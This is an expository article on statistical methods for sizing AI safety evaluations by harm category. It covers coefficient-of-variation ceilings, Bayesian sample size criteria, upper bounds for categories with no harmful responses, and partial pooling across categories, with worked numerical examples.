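# How Many Test Prompts Each Harm Category Needs: Bayesian Sample Sizes, Precision Ceilings and Partial Pooling

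## Harm rates by category and the sample size question

Safety evaluations of AI systems estimate how often a system produces harmful output. An evaluator sends the system a set of test prompts, and a human or an automated judge scores each response as harmful or harmless. A test prompt and its scored response form an *item*, and the *harm rate* is the share of items with a harmful response. For example, two harmful responses among 40 items give a harm rate of 5 per cent. Many evaluators also sort the prompts into *categories*, such as self-harm, fraud or illegal substances, and report a rate for each. The reliability of each category's rate depends largely on how many items the category contains, and the evaluator has to choose that number before the test begins.

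*Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) makes the general point that a single headline score can mask uneven performance, which is one reason to report harm rates by category. For example, twelve categories of equal size average 5 per cent if all of them are at 5 per cent, but also if eleven are at 4 per cent and one is at 16. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 provides a real example. Without a system prompt, the model gave harmless responses to 96.34 per cent of harmful requests across 16 policy areas, an overall harm rate of 3.66 per cent. Separate tables put the rate at zero for child safety, 0.72 per cent for suicide and self-harm, and 3.11 per cent for disordered eating. All three are below the overall rate, so if those prompts belong to the same pool, some of the other areas must be above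 it, and the overall rate does not show which.

The ranking of models can also change from one category to the next. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese-language safety benchmark, found this with adversarial questions, for which mean unsafe rates ranged from 18.27 to 23.59 per cent across seven broad categories. Illegal and non-compliant activities had the lowest unsafe rate but the highest rate of violations that a user could readily act on.

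Splitting the results by harm category, however, leaves few items in each. Each item requires a query to the system and a judgement of the response, which is expensive when a person has to make it. *Beyond Binary Labels* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark with 3,489 prompts and 84 harm labels, or about 42 prompts per label on average. One subset of the prompts contains direct requests and standard jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's refusals), and the other contains harmful requests hidden inside longer tasks. Unsafe rates ranged from 2 to 33 per cent on the first subset, while 8 of the 11 models exceeded 40 per cent on the second. An evaluator would therefore hesitate to merge the two, and keeping them separate leaves roughly 29 and 13 prompts per label. With 40 items and a true harm rate of 5 per cent, a test would produce two harmful responses on average,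 and about one test in eight would produce none.

### What a harm rate can describe

The *target population* of a harm rate is the full set of prompts that the evaluator wants the rate to describe. There are three candidates for it.

The narrowest is the fixed prompt set. Kawano and colleagues treat the complete evaluation set as a finite population and define the target for each category as a plain average over it. For harm, each prompt counts as 1 if the response is harmful and 0 if not, so the average is the harm rate. If 20 of 500 fraud prompts draw harmful responses, the harm rate is 4 per cent. An evaluator who has run and correctly scored all 500 has no sampling error, although the system may answer the same prompt differently on another day. The sample size question arises only when the set is too large to run in full.

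A second candidate is every prompt in a category that users send to a deployed system over, say, one month. Common requests then count for more than rare ones, and a test set may have a very different mix. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on its benchmark do not represent average production traffic, because the company built the benchmark from difficult production conversations, around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. A harm rate from such a set may be useful for comparing two models, but a regulator cannot learn from it how often users receive harmful answers.

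The widest target is every prompt that somebody could have written under the same heading. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguish "benchmark accuracy", which covers the questions in the set, from "generalized accuracy", which covers the broader universe of similar questions. The estimate can be the same for both, but the interval around it is wider for generalized accuracy, because a different choice of questions would have given a different result. According to NIST's summary of the publication, *New Report*, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, and evaluators often want to make the broader kind of claim.

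The broader statement has a further difficulty for harm categories because nobody has a list of all the prompts that belong to one. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared how several harm benchmarks rank the same models. In some categories, the ranking depended more on the benchmark than on the harm the category named. The comparison matched categories by label, so part of the disagreement may come from benchmarks using the same label for very different prompts. Either way, a category's name does not determine which prompts belong to it.

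Survey statisticians study a population by taking a *probability sample*, in which every unit of the population has a known, nonzero chance of selection. For its annual earnings survey, Britain's Office for National Statistics draws 1 per cent of employee jobs at random from tax records, about 180,000 jobs (ONS, 2018). Each sampled job therefore represents 100 jobs in the population, a number that Dagdoug and Haziza (2026), in *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling*, call the sampling weight. An evaluator with a log of 10,000 conversations can do the same by drawing 200 at random, which gives each conversation a one in fifty chance of selection. A prompt that a tester invented has no known chance of selection, and if testers kept the prompts that looked most likely to elicit harm, the measured harm rate has a selection bias that adding more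 prompts of the same kind will not remove.

### From a count to an estimate

Suppose that 4 of the 40 items in a category are harmful. The *direct estimate* uses only that category's items, so it is 4/40, or 10 per cent. If the items are drawn at random, this estimate is right on average over repeated samples. An estimate from a single sample can still be far off, since two fewer harmful items would have halved it.

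A Bayesian analysis starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution that expresses which harm rates are plausible before testing. For a proportion, the usual choice is the beta distribution. Its parameters, a and b, act like counts of harmful and harmless items already seen, so a prior with a = 1 and b = 19 has a mean of 5 per cent and carries the weight of 20 items. If the test items are independent and share one underlying harm rate, the number of harmful responses follows a binomial distribution. After y harmful responses in n items, the updated distribution, called the *posterior*, is again a beta distribution, with parameters a + y and b + n − y. Four harmful responses in 40 items turn the prior of 1 and 19 into a posterior of 5 and 55, whose mean is 5/60, or 8.3 per cent.

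An evaluator can use different priors to plan a test and to analyze its results. Simulating the test in advance requires a *design prior*, perhaps taken from an earlier model's results, but the evaluator may still prefer a vaguer *fitting prior* for the real data. In *Bayesian Sample Size Determination for Planning Hierarchical Bayes Small Area Estimates*, Dutey-Magni (2018) notes that using separate priors can be justified in official statistics because users sometimes object to published figures that rely on informative priors.

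Statistical offices commonly judge whether an estimate is precise enough by its *coefficient of variation* (CV), which is the standard deviation of the estimate divided by the estimate. In an ONS example, estimated weekly earnings of £400 with a CV of 10 per cent have a standard deviation of £40, and the true value probably lies between £321.60 and £478.40. The Bayesian CV is the posterior standard deviation divided by the posterior mean. The table shows both forms for a category of 40 items, and the Bayesian columns use the prior of 1 and 19.

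| Harmful responses in 40 items | Direct estimate | CV of direct estimate | Posterior mean | Posterior CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | undefined | 1.7% | 98% |
| 2 | 5% | 69% | 5.0% | 56% |
| 4 | 10% | 47% | 8.3% | 42% |

With no harmful responses, the direct form divides by zero, but the posterior still gives a usable, though very uncertain, rate. The CV also depends on whether the evaluator reports the harm rate or the harmless rate. A standard deviation of one percentage point is a CV of 20 per cent for a harm rate of 5 per cent, but about 1 per cent for the matching harmless rate of 95 per cent. A developer who publishes harmless rates could meet almost any CV limit with a few dozen items, so the limit is informative only for the harm rate.

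The prior of 1 and 19 was an arbitrary choice. *Partial pooling* replaces it with information from the other categories. One model estimates all the rates together and pulls each estimate towards a value predicted from the rest. Suppose the categories together average 5 per cent, and one has 4 harmful responses in 40. Its estimate would be 10 per cent if we ignored the other categories, and 5 per cent if we treated them all as identical. If the true rates differ with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, partial pooling gives about a quarter of the weight to the category's own items and estimates roughly 6.3 per cent. That standard deviation is the *between-category spread*, written σ. A larger σ or more items would move the estimate back towards 10 per cent. Partial pooling makes the estimates more precise, but it pulls this one towards the average even if the category's true rate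 is 10 per cent.

### Small area estimation and the suppression of unreliable cells

Statistical offices faced the problem of categories with little data long before AI evaluators did. A national survey may have a large sample but still reach only a few people in a given district or age group. *Small area estimation* is the branch of survey statistics that addresses this with models that share information across groups. Its standard model comes from a 1979 paper by Fay and Herriot. As Kawano and colleagues describe it, the model shrinks every direct estimate towards a regression line shared by all the areas, and shrinks the least precise estimates most.

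The same offices had to decide when a figure is too imprecise to publish. ONS usually suppresses earnings figures whose CV exceeds 20 per cent and regards them as unreliable for practical purposes. ECLAC, the UN's regional commission for Latin America and the Caribbean, reports that many national institutes judge precision by the CV, and lists responses that range from labelling a figure "use with caution" to leaving it out. Planners also use the 20 per cent limit when designing surveys. Dutey-Magni cites a local extension of the English Labour Force Survey in 2000/01, whose designers wanted to stay within that limit for economic activity counts in about 6,000 districts, and applies the same *CV ceiling* in a Bayesian procedure for choosing the sample size.

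One reason to suppress imprecise estimates rather than print them with a warning is the length of the tables. The US National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) argues that fixed standards matter most in large reports, where nobody can assess every estimate individually and there is no room to print a measure of precision beside each. A reader who scans such a table for the worst value will often pick a noisy estimate, and readers are likely to scan a table of harm rates this way.

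The 20 per cent ceiling is a convention, though, and statistical offices differ. Statistics Canada's *Quality level guidelines based on the CV of a particular estimate* allow release without comment at a CV of up to 16.5 per cent, call for a warning up to 33.3 per cent and recommend against release above that. For proportions, NCHS relies on a minimum sample size and on the absolute and relative width of a confidence interval. An evaluator who adopts the 20 per cent ceiling is therefore using a convention that has worked for published statistics, and could defend a looser or stricter one if the decision called for it.

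### An example with twelve categories

One invented example is enough to compare the methods. An evaluator reports harm rates for twelve categories. The true rates average 5 per cent, with a standard deviation σ of 2 percentage points, so about eight of the twelve would typically lie between 3 and 7 per cent. The report may include only rates with a CV of 20 per cent or less. The 5 per cent average is somewhat above the 3.66 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and far below the rates on the adversarial Chinese questions.

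The ceiling on the standard deviation rises with the harm rate, from 0.6 percentage points for a category at 3 per cent to 1 point at 5 per cent and 1.4 points at 7 per cent. This makes the safest categories the hardest to report. A category at 5 per cent that just meets the ceiling has a 95 per cent interval from about 3 to 7 per cent, which is as wide as the band that holds most of the categories. Meeting the ceiling therefore gives a rough rate for each category but not a reliable ranking.

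An evaluator with a limited budget needs to know how many prompts each category requires to stay under the precision ceiling. They also need to know whether partial pooling reduces that number when the prompts are not a random sample of the population the rates are supposed to describe.

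## Theory: the items one category needs on its own

Suppose an evaluator draws n items at random from a category whose true harm rate is p. The direct estimate then has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/n). Dividing by p gives its coefficient of variation:

CV = √((1−p)/(np))

The same formula appears in Eurostat's *Handbook on precision requirements and variance estimation for ESS household surveys* (2013), a guide for the statistical offices of the European Union. Setting the CV equal to a ceiling c and solving for n gives the number of items the evaluator needs:

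n = (1−p)/(p c²)

For a ceiling of 20 per cent, 1/c² is 25, so the requirement is 25(1−p)/p.

| True harm rate | Items needed for a CV of 20% | Expected harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 225 | 22.5 |
| 5% | 475 | 23.8 |
| 1% | 2,475 | 24.8 |
| 0.1% | 24,975 | 25.0 |

The number of items grows more than a hundredfold down the table, but the expected number of harmful responses changes little. This expected number is (1−p)/c², which is close to 25 whenever harm is rare. A count of rare events has a variance about equal to its mean, so a count with a mean of 25 has a standard deviation of about 5, or one fifth of the mean. To meet a 20 per cent ceiling, the evaluator therefore has to run enough items to observe about 25 harmful responses.

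Other CV ceilings convert to counts in the same way. *Creating local estimates from a population health survey* reports that the Australian Bureau of Statistics urges caution with estimates that have a CV above 25 per cent and suppresses those with a CV above 50 per cent. These limits correspond to 16 and 4 harmful responses. A 10 per cent ceiling would require 100.

In the twelve-category example, 475 items per category come to 5,700. That total is too low if the rates differ, because categories with below-average rates need more extra items than those with above-average rates save. If six categories had rates of 3 per cent and six had rates of 7, the standard deviation would still be 2 points, but they would need 809 and 333 items each, for a total of 6,852. The rates Anthropic published for Claude Opus 5 would require even more items, with 779 for disordered eating and 3,448 for suicide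 and self-harm. A benchmark with 42 prompts per label, the average in *Beyond Binary Labels*, can meet the precision ceiling only for harm rates above 37 per cent. All of these figures assume independent items, and near-duplicate prompts would raise them.

### Clean categories never pass

The Bayesian CV leads to almost the same rule. A beta posterior with parameters α and β has mean α/(α+β) and variance αβ/((α+β)²(α+β+1)). Dividing the variance by the squared mean gives:

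CV² = β/(α(α+β+1))

With a Beta(a, b) prior and y harmful responses in n items, the posterior has α = a + y and β = b + n − y. When harm is rare, β is nearly as large as α + β + 1, so the CV is close to 1/√(a + y). The evaluator again needs a + y to be about 25, which takes about 25 − a harmful responses.

If no response is harmful, then under a uniform prior, which treats all harm rates as equally plausible (a = b = 1), the formula becomes CV² = (n+1)/(n+3). The CV is 58 per cent before any testing, 92 per cent after 10 clean items, 98 per cent after 40 and 99.9 per cent after 1,000. It rises towards 100 per cent because the posterior mean shrinks slightly faster than the standard deviation. After 1,000 clean items, both are about 0.1 percentage points. The evaluator has learned that harm is rare, but a 20 per cent ceiling on the CV would still keep the rate out of the report. Anthropic's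 zero for child safety would exceed that ceiling however many prompts the company had run.

A different prior changes the limit but seldom changes whether the category passes. As clean items accumulate, the CV approaches 1/√a, which is 141 per cent for another common default, a = b = 0.5. To pass a category with no harmful responses, the evaluator would need a prior with a of about 25. The category would then pass before the evaluator ran the first item, because such a prior already contains the required evidence.

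### Planning before the data arrive

The sample size formula requires the harm rate, which is what the evaluator is trying to estimate. Even a correct guess does not guarantee that the sample will meet the precision ceiling. At a true rate of 5 per cent, a sample of 475 items meets the ceiling only if it contains at least 24 harmful responses, which happens about half the time. Raising that chance to 90 per cent takes about 630 items.

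The same difficulty affects any Bayesian plan, because the posterior variance depends on data that do not exist yet. M’Lan, Joseph and Wolfson (2008), in *Bayesian Sample Size Determination for Binomial Proportions*, compare several ways to deal with it. All of them use a prior to predict which counts are likely, and they differ in what the planner requires across those counts:

- **Average posterior variance.** The planner keeps the variance below a limit on average over the predicted data.
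- **Average length.** The planner fixes the probability inside the interval, say 95 per cent, and limits the interval's average length.
- **Average coverage.** The planner fixes the length and requires an average probability of at least 95 per cent inside the interval.
- **Worst outcome.** The interval must be short enough for every possible count, or for every count in a set of likely ones.

Their example is a study of osteoporosis in women aged 80 and over. An earlier study estimated the prevalence at 42 per cent, and the new one needs a 95 per cent interval 5 percentage points wide. The worst-outcome criterion requires 1,487 women, and meeting the target only on average requires 1,420. The two sizes are close because 42 per cent is near 50 per cent, where a proportion is hardest to estimate in absolute terms. M’Lan and colleagues therefore suggest that a planner who can recruit the larger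 sample might prefer it. A median criterion gives 1,133, but its formula treats every possible count as equally likely, so it is a poor guide when the prior favours low rates.

For rare harm, the gap between the average and worst case is much wider. A beta prior with parameters 6 and 112 has a mean of 5.1 per cent and a standard deviation of 2.0 points, which matches the twelve-category example. Suppose the evaluator wants a posterior standard deviation of at most 1 percentage point. On average, 361 items achieve this. Guaranteeing it takes 2,381 items, because in the worst case half the responses are harmful. Few evaluators with that prior would run that many items for the guarantee. No number of items can guarantee a CV ceiling, since the worst case is then that no responses are harmful.

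The average criterion has the opposite weakness, since with 361 items the posterior standard deviation stays within 1 point in only about 56 per cent of the predicted data sets. Martin and Elster (2020), in *The variation of the posterior variance and Bayesian sample size determination*, propose a compromise. The planner computes the mean of the posterior variance over the predicted data, adds k times its standard deviation, and chooses the smallest n for which the sum is below the limit. Setting k to zero gives the average criterion, and they mostly use k = 2.

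They tested this on data sets large enough to supply a true answer. In one, they used the lengths of a million pop songs to estimate the average length with a posterior standard deviation below 20 seconds. For one choice of prior, the average criterion gave a sample size of 24 songs, and random samples of that size met the target 49.9 per cent of the time. The new criterion gave 49 songs and met the target 88.7 per cent of the time. Results were similar for goals in 5,784 international football matches. The average criterion rarely succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time unless the prior overestimated the scoring rate, while the new one succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time for many priors.

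In the harm example, the criterion with k = 2 raises the requirement from 361 items to 690, and the predicted success rate from 56 to 96 per cent. Martin and Elster also prove more generally that, for tight limits, the sample grows by a factor of 1 + kγ, where γ is the coefficient of variation, under the prior, of the variance that a single item contributes. For a harm rate that variance is p(1−p), and the prior of 6 and 112 gives γ = 0.37, so the factor for k = 2 approaches 1.74 as the limits tighten.

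The success rates depend on the prior being roughly right. Martin and Elster show that as the limit tightens, the chance of success tends to 1 if k is above a threshold k* and to 0 if k is below it. The threshold is the number of prior standard deviations by which the true value of p(1−p) exceeds its prior mean, or zero if it does not exceed it. In the harm example, k* is 1.9 for a category with a true rate of 9 per cent and 2.4 for one at 10 per cent, so as the limit tightens, a plan with k = 2 would work for the first but eventually fail for the second. The planner can protect against this by widening the prior or raising its mean, but widening has little effect under the average criterion.

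This criterion limits the variance and is hard to apply to a CV ceiling, because the quantity to average would be (1−p)/p, which grows without limit as p approaches zero. Its mean is infinite under a uniform prior, and its variance is finite only if the prior's a is above 2. It is simpler to directly control the probability of meeting the accuracy target. *Sample Size for Testing Homogeneity of Two a Priori Dependent Binomial Populations* (Katsis, 2004) does this for tests that compare two proportions. Katsis chooses the sample size so that the probability of missing the target stays below a set level, 30 per cent in his examples.

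### Design and fitting priors

The probability of success depends on both the design prior and the fitting prior. The planner can calculate it in four steps:

1. Draw a harm rate from the design prior.
2. Simulate the number of harmful responses in n items at that rate.
3. Compute the posterior CV with the fitting prior, and check it against the ceiling.
4. Repeat many times, and increase n until the share of successes is high enough.

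Take the prior of 6 and 112 as the design prior and the uniform prior as the fitting prior. With a 20 per cent ceiling, the results are as follows:

| Items per category | Chance that one category passes | Items for twelve categories |
|---|---|---|
| 475 | 51% | 5,700 |
| 920 | 90% | 11,040 |
| 1,700 | 99% | 20,400 |

With 475 items per category, about half of the categories would be missing from the report. With 920 items per category, the evaluator should still expect to leave out about one of the twelve. A 90 per cent chance of publishing all twelve requires about 1,700 items in each, more than three times the number the simple formula gives. Most of the increase comes from categories whose true rates are well below 5 per cent. An evaluator could avoid some of the increase by running items until enough harmful responses appear, instead of fixing the number in advance.

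The fitting prior also affects the result. If the evaluator also uses the prior of 6 and 112 for the analysis, a sample of 475 items succeeds 71 per cent of the time instead of 51, because the category now needs only 18 harmful responses to pass instead of 23. This gain comes from the prior, so a reader who doubts the prior has no reason to accept the smaller sample it allows. Partial pooling makes such a prior easier to defend because it estimates it from the other categories.

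Agreement on the design prior matters less, because a poor choice wastes money or leaves cells blank but does not change the published rates. It can still change the sample size a lot. M'Lan and colleagues compare three priors, each equivalent to six observations, for a 95 per cent interval 10 percentage points wide. The average-length criterion gives 319 observations for a prior mean of one half, 277 for one third and 151 for one sixth. They suggest computing the sample size for a range of priors and taking the largest. Under a CV ceiling, the largest sample comes from the prior that puts the most weight on low harm rates, so the range needs a lower limit above zero.

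### The case against a CV ceiling

Eurostat generally advises against using the CV for proportions, because the sample needed to meet a given ceiling tends to infinity as the proportion approaches zero. It recommends limiting the standard error, in percentage points, instead. Its example applies a stricter CV ceiling of 5 per cent to figures from the 1990 French census. Estimating the share of retired factory workers, who were 5 per cent of the population, would take a sample of 8,000. Estimating the share of clergy, who were 0.1 per cent, would take 400,000.

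A related objection is that the formula requires different numbers of items for the harm rate and the harmless rate. When the harm rate is 5 per cent, it requires 475 items to estimate the harm rate but only 2 to estimate the harmless rate. Singh and Westlake list this kind of inconsistency among the known problems of the CV, along with the difficulty of interpreting the CV when an estimate is near zero.

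The CV remains common in practice. ECLAC's *Methodological recommendations on the measurement of the quality of household survey figures* (2024) covers 30 statistical operations at 11 Latin American institutions, and all 30 operations used the CV. The most common threshold was 15 per cent, followed by 20 and 30 per cent.

Some offices have nevertheless dropped the CV for proportions. Chile's National Institute of Statistics did so in 2020. It first considered a flat 15 per cent ceiling, but according to ECLAC this required very small standard errors at low prevalence, even where a wider interval would have been useful for decisions. The institute then tried ceilings that changed in steps with the proportion. Under these, a proportion just below a step could have a larger standard error than one just above it, which the institute considered unreasonable. It settled on a standard error limit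 that is a quadratic function of the proportion.

The US National Center for Health Statistics made a similar change in 2017. In its earlier publications, it had often marked or suppressed estimates with a relative standard error (another name for the CV) above 30 per cent. Parker, Talih and Malec (2017), in *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions*, explain that this measure can be too conservative for very small proportions and too liberal for very large ones. The new standards use the width of a 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated with the Clopper-Pearson method, which is reliable even when there are few events:

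| Width of the 95% interval | Decision |
|---|---|
| 5 percentage points or less | Publish |
| Between 5 and 30 points | Publish if the width is at most 130% of the estimate |
| 30 points or more | Suppress |

The estimate must also rest on a sample of at least 30. If there are no events, a member of staff reviews the estimate, because Parker and colleagues think the absence of events may be important. If a proportion passes but its complement fails, the office publishes the proportion with a footnote about the complement. A developer who followed this rule and published a harmless rate might have to warn readers that the matching harm rate is unreliable.

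The center still uses relative precision in some of its rules. According to NCHS's *Reliability of Estimates*, it applies the relative standard error to means. The 130 per cent condition is also relative, and for rare events it corresponds to a CV of roughly 30 per cent. For example, 11 harmful responses in 220 items give a rate of 5 per cent and an interval from about 2.5 to 8.8 per cent. The interval's width is 125 per cent of the estimate, which is within the limit, so the rate can be published with fewer than half of the 475 items that a 20 per cent CV ceiling requires.

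The larger change is for rates close to zero, where an interval width of 5 points is enough. One harmful response in 110 items gives an interval from 0.02 to 4.96 per cent, which would pass even though the CV is about 100 per cent. A category with no harmful responses reaches a width of 5 points at 72 items and then goes to review.

*NCHS Data Presentation Standards for Rates and Counts* (Parker, 2022) reports that the 2017 standards usually led to more published estimates than the earlier criteria. *Evaluation of the National Center for Health Statistics data presentation standards* (Talih, Irimata and colleagues) found a similar increase when it compared the center's later standards on rates, such as health care visits per person, with rules based on sample size and relative standard error. In its simulations, the intervals also contained the true rate as often as they should.

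Publishing more estimates helps only if readers can interpret them. According to slides from the US Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology (FCSM), data on small groups can be necessary for decisions even if they never meet conventional standards, but misinterpreted figures can damage trust in the agency. Both points apply to harm rates, because the rarest harms are often the most serious, and a developer or journalist may quote a rate based on a single harmful response without its interval.

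### Fixed widths and upper bounds

Fixed widths also have a weakness when harm is rare. The table compares a CV ceiling of 20 per cent with a limit of 1 percentage point on the standard deviation, which gives an interval of about 2 points on either side. The last column shows how many items an evaluator needs, if all are clean, to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the harm rate is below the value in the first column.

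| Harm rate | Items for a CV of 20% | Items for a standard deviation of 1 point | Clean items for an upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 225 | 900 | 29 |
| 5% | 475 | 475 | 59 |
| 1% | 2,475 | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 24,975 | 10 | 2,995 |

The first two rules require the same number of items at a harm rate of 5 per cent. As the rate falls below that, the fixed limit requires fewer items and the relative one requires more. At 0.1 per cent, 10 items satisfy the fixed limit, but almost certainly none would produce a harmful response, and the test could not distinguish a rate of 0.1 per cent from one of 5 per cent. In a million requests, a rate of 0.1 per cent means 1,000 harmful responses and a rate of 0.5 per cent means 5,000. An evaluator who cares about this difference needs relative precision. As an exception to its own advice, Eurostat says that a CV may be preferable when a proportion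 becomes more relevant as it approaches zero. It adds that planners should then set a low value of the proportion below which the requirement no longer applies.

For harm rates below that value, an upper bound can be used instead. If the true rate is p, the chance of n items in a row without harm is (1−p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. Solving (1−p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is approximately 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If 300 items produce no harm, the upper bound is therefore about 1 per cent. A Bayesian calculation with a uniform prior gives nearly the same bound, with n + 1 in place of n.

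An upper bound takes far fewer items than an estimate. Showing that a rate is below 1 per cent takes 299 items with no harmful responses, about an eighth of the 2,475 needed to estimate a rate of 1 per cent with a CV of 20 per cent. However, a harmful response can appear even when the true rate is below 1 per cent. All 299 items will be clean about 74 per cent of the time if the true rate is 0.1 per cent, but only 22 per cent of the time if it is 0.5 per cent. One harmful response raises the bound to about 4.7/n, or 1.6 per cent for 299 items.

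Before the test, an evaluator can decide to publish a rate where the CV is within the ceiling and an upper bound where it is not. With 475 items per category, the evaluator would then report a clean category as "below 0.63 per cent", whereas a CV ceiling alone would have left the cell blank.

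## Theory: how much partial pooling can save

At a harm rate of 5 per cent, a category with 356 items produces about 18 harmful responses and a CV of 23 per cent, so its own data are not enough to meet a 20 per cent ceiling. Partial pooling can bring the CV under the ceiling. The gain depends mainly on how similar the categories are, and the standard small area estimation model gives a formula for it.

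### The Fay–Herriot model

The model combines an assumption about sampling with an assumption about the categories. The direct estimate z of a category's harm rate θ varies around θ with variance d, and the true rates vary around a common mean μ with variance σ². Both distributions are normal:

z | θ ~ N(θ, d)

θ ~ N(μ, σ²)

The pooled estimate is a weighted average of the direct estimate and the mean:

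γz + (1 − γ)μ, where γ = σ²/(σ² + d)

In the twelve-category example, σ is 2 percentage points, so σ² is 4. With 40 items and a rate of 5 per cent, d is 11.9 and γ is about 0.25, the same weight as in the earlier example of pooling. With 356 items, d falls to 1.3 and γ rises to 0.75. As items are added, the estimate approaches the direct one even if the assumption about the categories is wrong. Kawano and colleagues point out that both assumptions therefore matter most in the smallest categories, where the estimates depend most on data from the other categories and the normal approximation for z is least accurate.

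When harm is rare, a category may have no harmful responses, and the usual estimate of d, z(1−z)/n, is then zero. This makes the weight γ equal to 1, so the model estimates a harm rate of exactly zero with no uncertainty. Sugasawa, Tamae and Kubokawa (2015), in *Bayesian Estimators for Small Area Models Shrinking Both Means and Variances*, criticize the convention of treating estimated sampling variances as known. Their model also pools the variances, so each category's variance is a compromise between its own estimate and a common value. A simpler remedy for harm rates is the beta-binomial model, which works with the counts directly and needs no separate estimate of d.

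### The saving for a category at the average rate

Suppose the evaluator knows μ and σ. The posterior variance V then follows from adding precisions (the reciprocals of variances):

1/V = 1/d + 1/σ²

For a category with harm rate p, d is p(1−p)/n. Solving for n gives the number of items needed for a posterior variance of V:

n = p(1−p)(1/V − 1/σ²)

Without pooling, the term 1/σ² disappears. Pooling therefore saves p(1−p)/σ² items, whatever precision the evaluator wants. In the example this is 0.0475/0.0004, or about 119 items. A 20 per cent ceiling at a rate of 5 per cent allows a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Reaching that precision takes 475 items without pooling and about 356 with it, a quarter fewer.

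For a category at the average rate, partial pooling saves a share (c/κ)² of the prompts, where c is the CV ceiling and κ is the spread divided by the average rate (σ/μ). The table shows this share for an average rate of 5 per cent and a ceiling of 20 per cent.

| Spread σ (points) | κ | Items saved | Items still needed | Share saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 19 | 456 | 4% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 53 | 422 | 11% |
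| 2 | 0.4 | 119 | 356 | 25% |
| 1.5 | 0.3 | 211 | 264 | 44% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 475 | 0 | 100% |

The saving depends on the square of the spread, σ, so a small error in σ changes it a lot. The saving is also a larger share of the total when the ceiling is loose. At a 30 per cent ceiling, a category needs 211 items on its own. With σ at 2 points, it borrows 119 of these, more than half, and needs only 92 more.

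In the last row of the table, a category's rate qualifies for publication before the evaluator has run a single item in it. If σ is 1 point, the model starts every category at a rate of 5 per cent with a standard deviation of 1 point, so the CV is exactly 20 per cent. This rate is based on measurements of other categories and the assumption that this one resembles them. If the category's true rate were 12 per cent, the published figure would still be 5 per cent, with the same CV. The assumption may be reasonable, but a reader of the report would take the figure for a test result.

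Covariates can increase the saving by reducing σ. If an automated judge's scores, for example, help predict which categories have high rates, the model replaces μ with a separate prediction for each category, and σ measures only the variation that the predictions leave unexplained. A covariate that explained half of the variance between categories would lower σ from 2 points to 1.4 and double the saving from 25 to 50 per cent. Most of the practical benefit may come from covariates, since Kawano and colleagues found that pooling without them barely improved on direct estimates of one model's benchmark accuracy.

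Categories away from the average save different amounts. In the earlier case of six categories at 3 per cent and six at 7 per cent, if each must have a standard deviation of one fifth of its true rate, the low-rate categories need 736 items each instead of 809, and the high-rate ones need about 170 instead of 333. The total falls from 6,852 to about 5,430. Pooling saves the most in the high-rate categories, which already needed fewer items, and only 9 per cent in the low-rate categories, which account for most of the total.

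### A prior worth 118 items

The beta-binomial model gives nearly the same answer in terms of counts. It assumes that the true rates follow a beta distribution. If that distribution has mean μ and standard deviation σ, its parameters satisfy:

a + b = μ(1−μ)/σ² − 1

For the twelve categories, a + b is about 118, with a close to 6 and b close to 112, which is the design prior used earlier. Partial pooling therefore adds the equivalent of 118 items with 6 harmful responses to each category's data. Meeting the ceiling requires about 24 harmful responses, so about 18 must come from the category's own items, and 356 items produce that many on average.

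As before, a sample size that meets the ceiling on average has only an even chance of meeting it in a given evaluation. If the evaluator draws the true rate from the same prior, with parameters 6 and 112, a 90 per cent chance of meeting the ceiling takes about 730 items per category, compared with 920 under the uniform fitting prior. For twelve categories, the total falls from 11,040 to about 8,760, or about a fifth fewer items.

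The counts also explain the extreme rows of the table. A spread of 1 point corresponds to a prior with a of about 24, so it already contains all the harmful responses that the ceiling asks for. A spread of 5 points corresponds to a prior worth only 18 items. (The beta form is preferable here for another reason: a normal distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 5 would put about one rate in six below zero.)

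### An unusual category

Suppose one category has 3 harmful responses in 300 items, and the prior from the other categories is still Beta(6, 112). The posterior is then equivalent to 9 harmful responses in 418 items.

| | Estimated harm rate | Standard deviation | CV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | 1.00% | 0.57 points | 57% |
| Beta-binomial pooling | 2.15% | 0.71 points | 33% |

Pooling reduces the CV from 57 to 33 per cent only because it more than doubles the estimate; the standard deviation increases. Under Statistics Canada's guidelines, the pooled rate's CV is just low enough for release with a warning, while the direct rate's is too high for release. A CV ceiling therefore favours models that pull low rates upward, and an evaluator who compares models by how many categories pass will tend to choose one that raises them too much.

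The result also depends on the model. A Fay–Herriot model that estimates d from the category's own 3 harmful responses would give a rate of 1.3 per cent and a CV of 42 per cent. It pools less because the low count makes the direct estimate look precise.

If the true rate in this category is 1 per cent, the beta-binomial estimate is too high by about 1.15 points on average, and its typical error (the root of the mean squared error) is 1.2 points, compared with 0.57 points for the direct estimate. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing interpretability for Bayesian basket trial designs by effective sample size*, express such a loss as a number of patients. They study *basket trials*, which test one treatment in several groups of patients at once, and calculate how many patients a separate analysis of one group would need to match the mean squared error of the pooled estimate. They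 then subtract the number actually enrolled to get the amount borrowed, which is negative when pooling increases the error. By this measure, the pooled estimate from 300 items is as accurate as a direct estimate from 66, a loss of 234 items.

With 300 items in each category and the same prior, pooling reduces the error for categories with true rates between about 2.8 and 9.2 per cent and increases it for the rest. Most categories in the example fall within that range. Those outside it are likely to be the ones a safety team cares about, such as a harm the developer has trained hard against or one it has overlooked.

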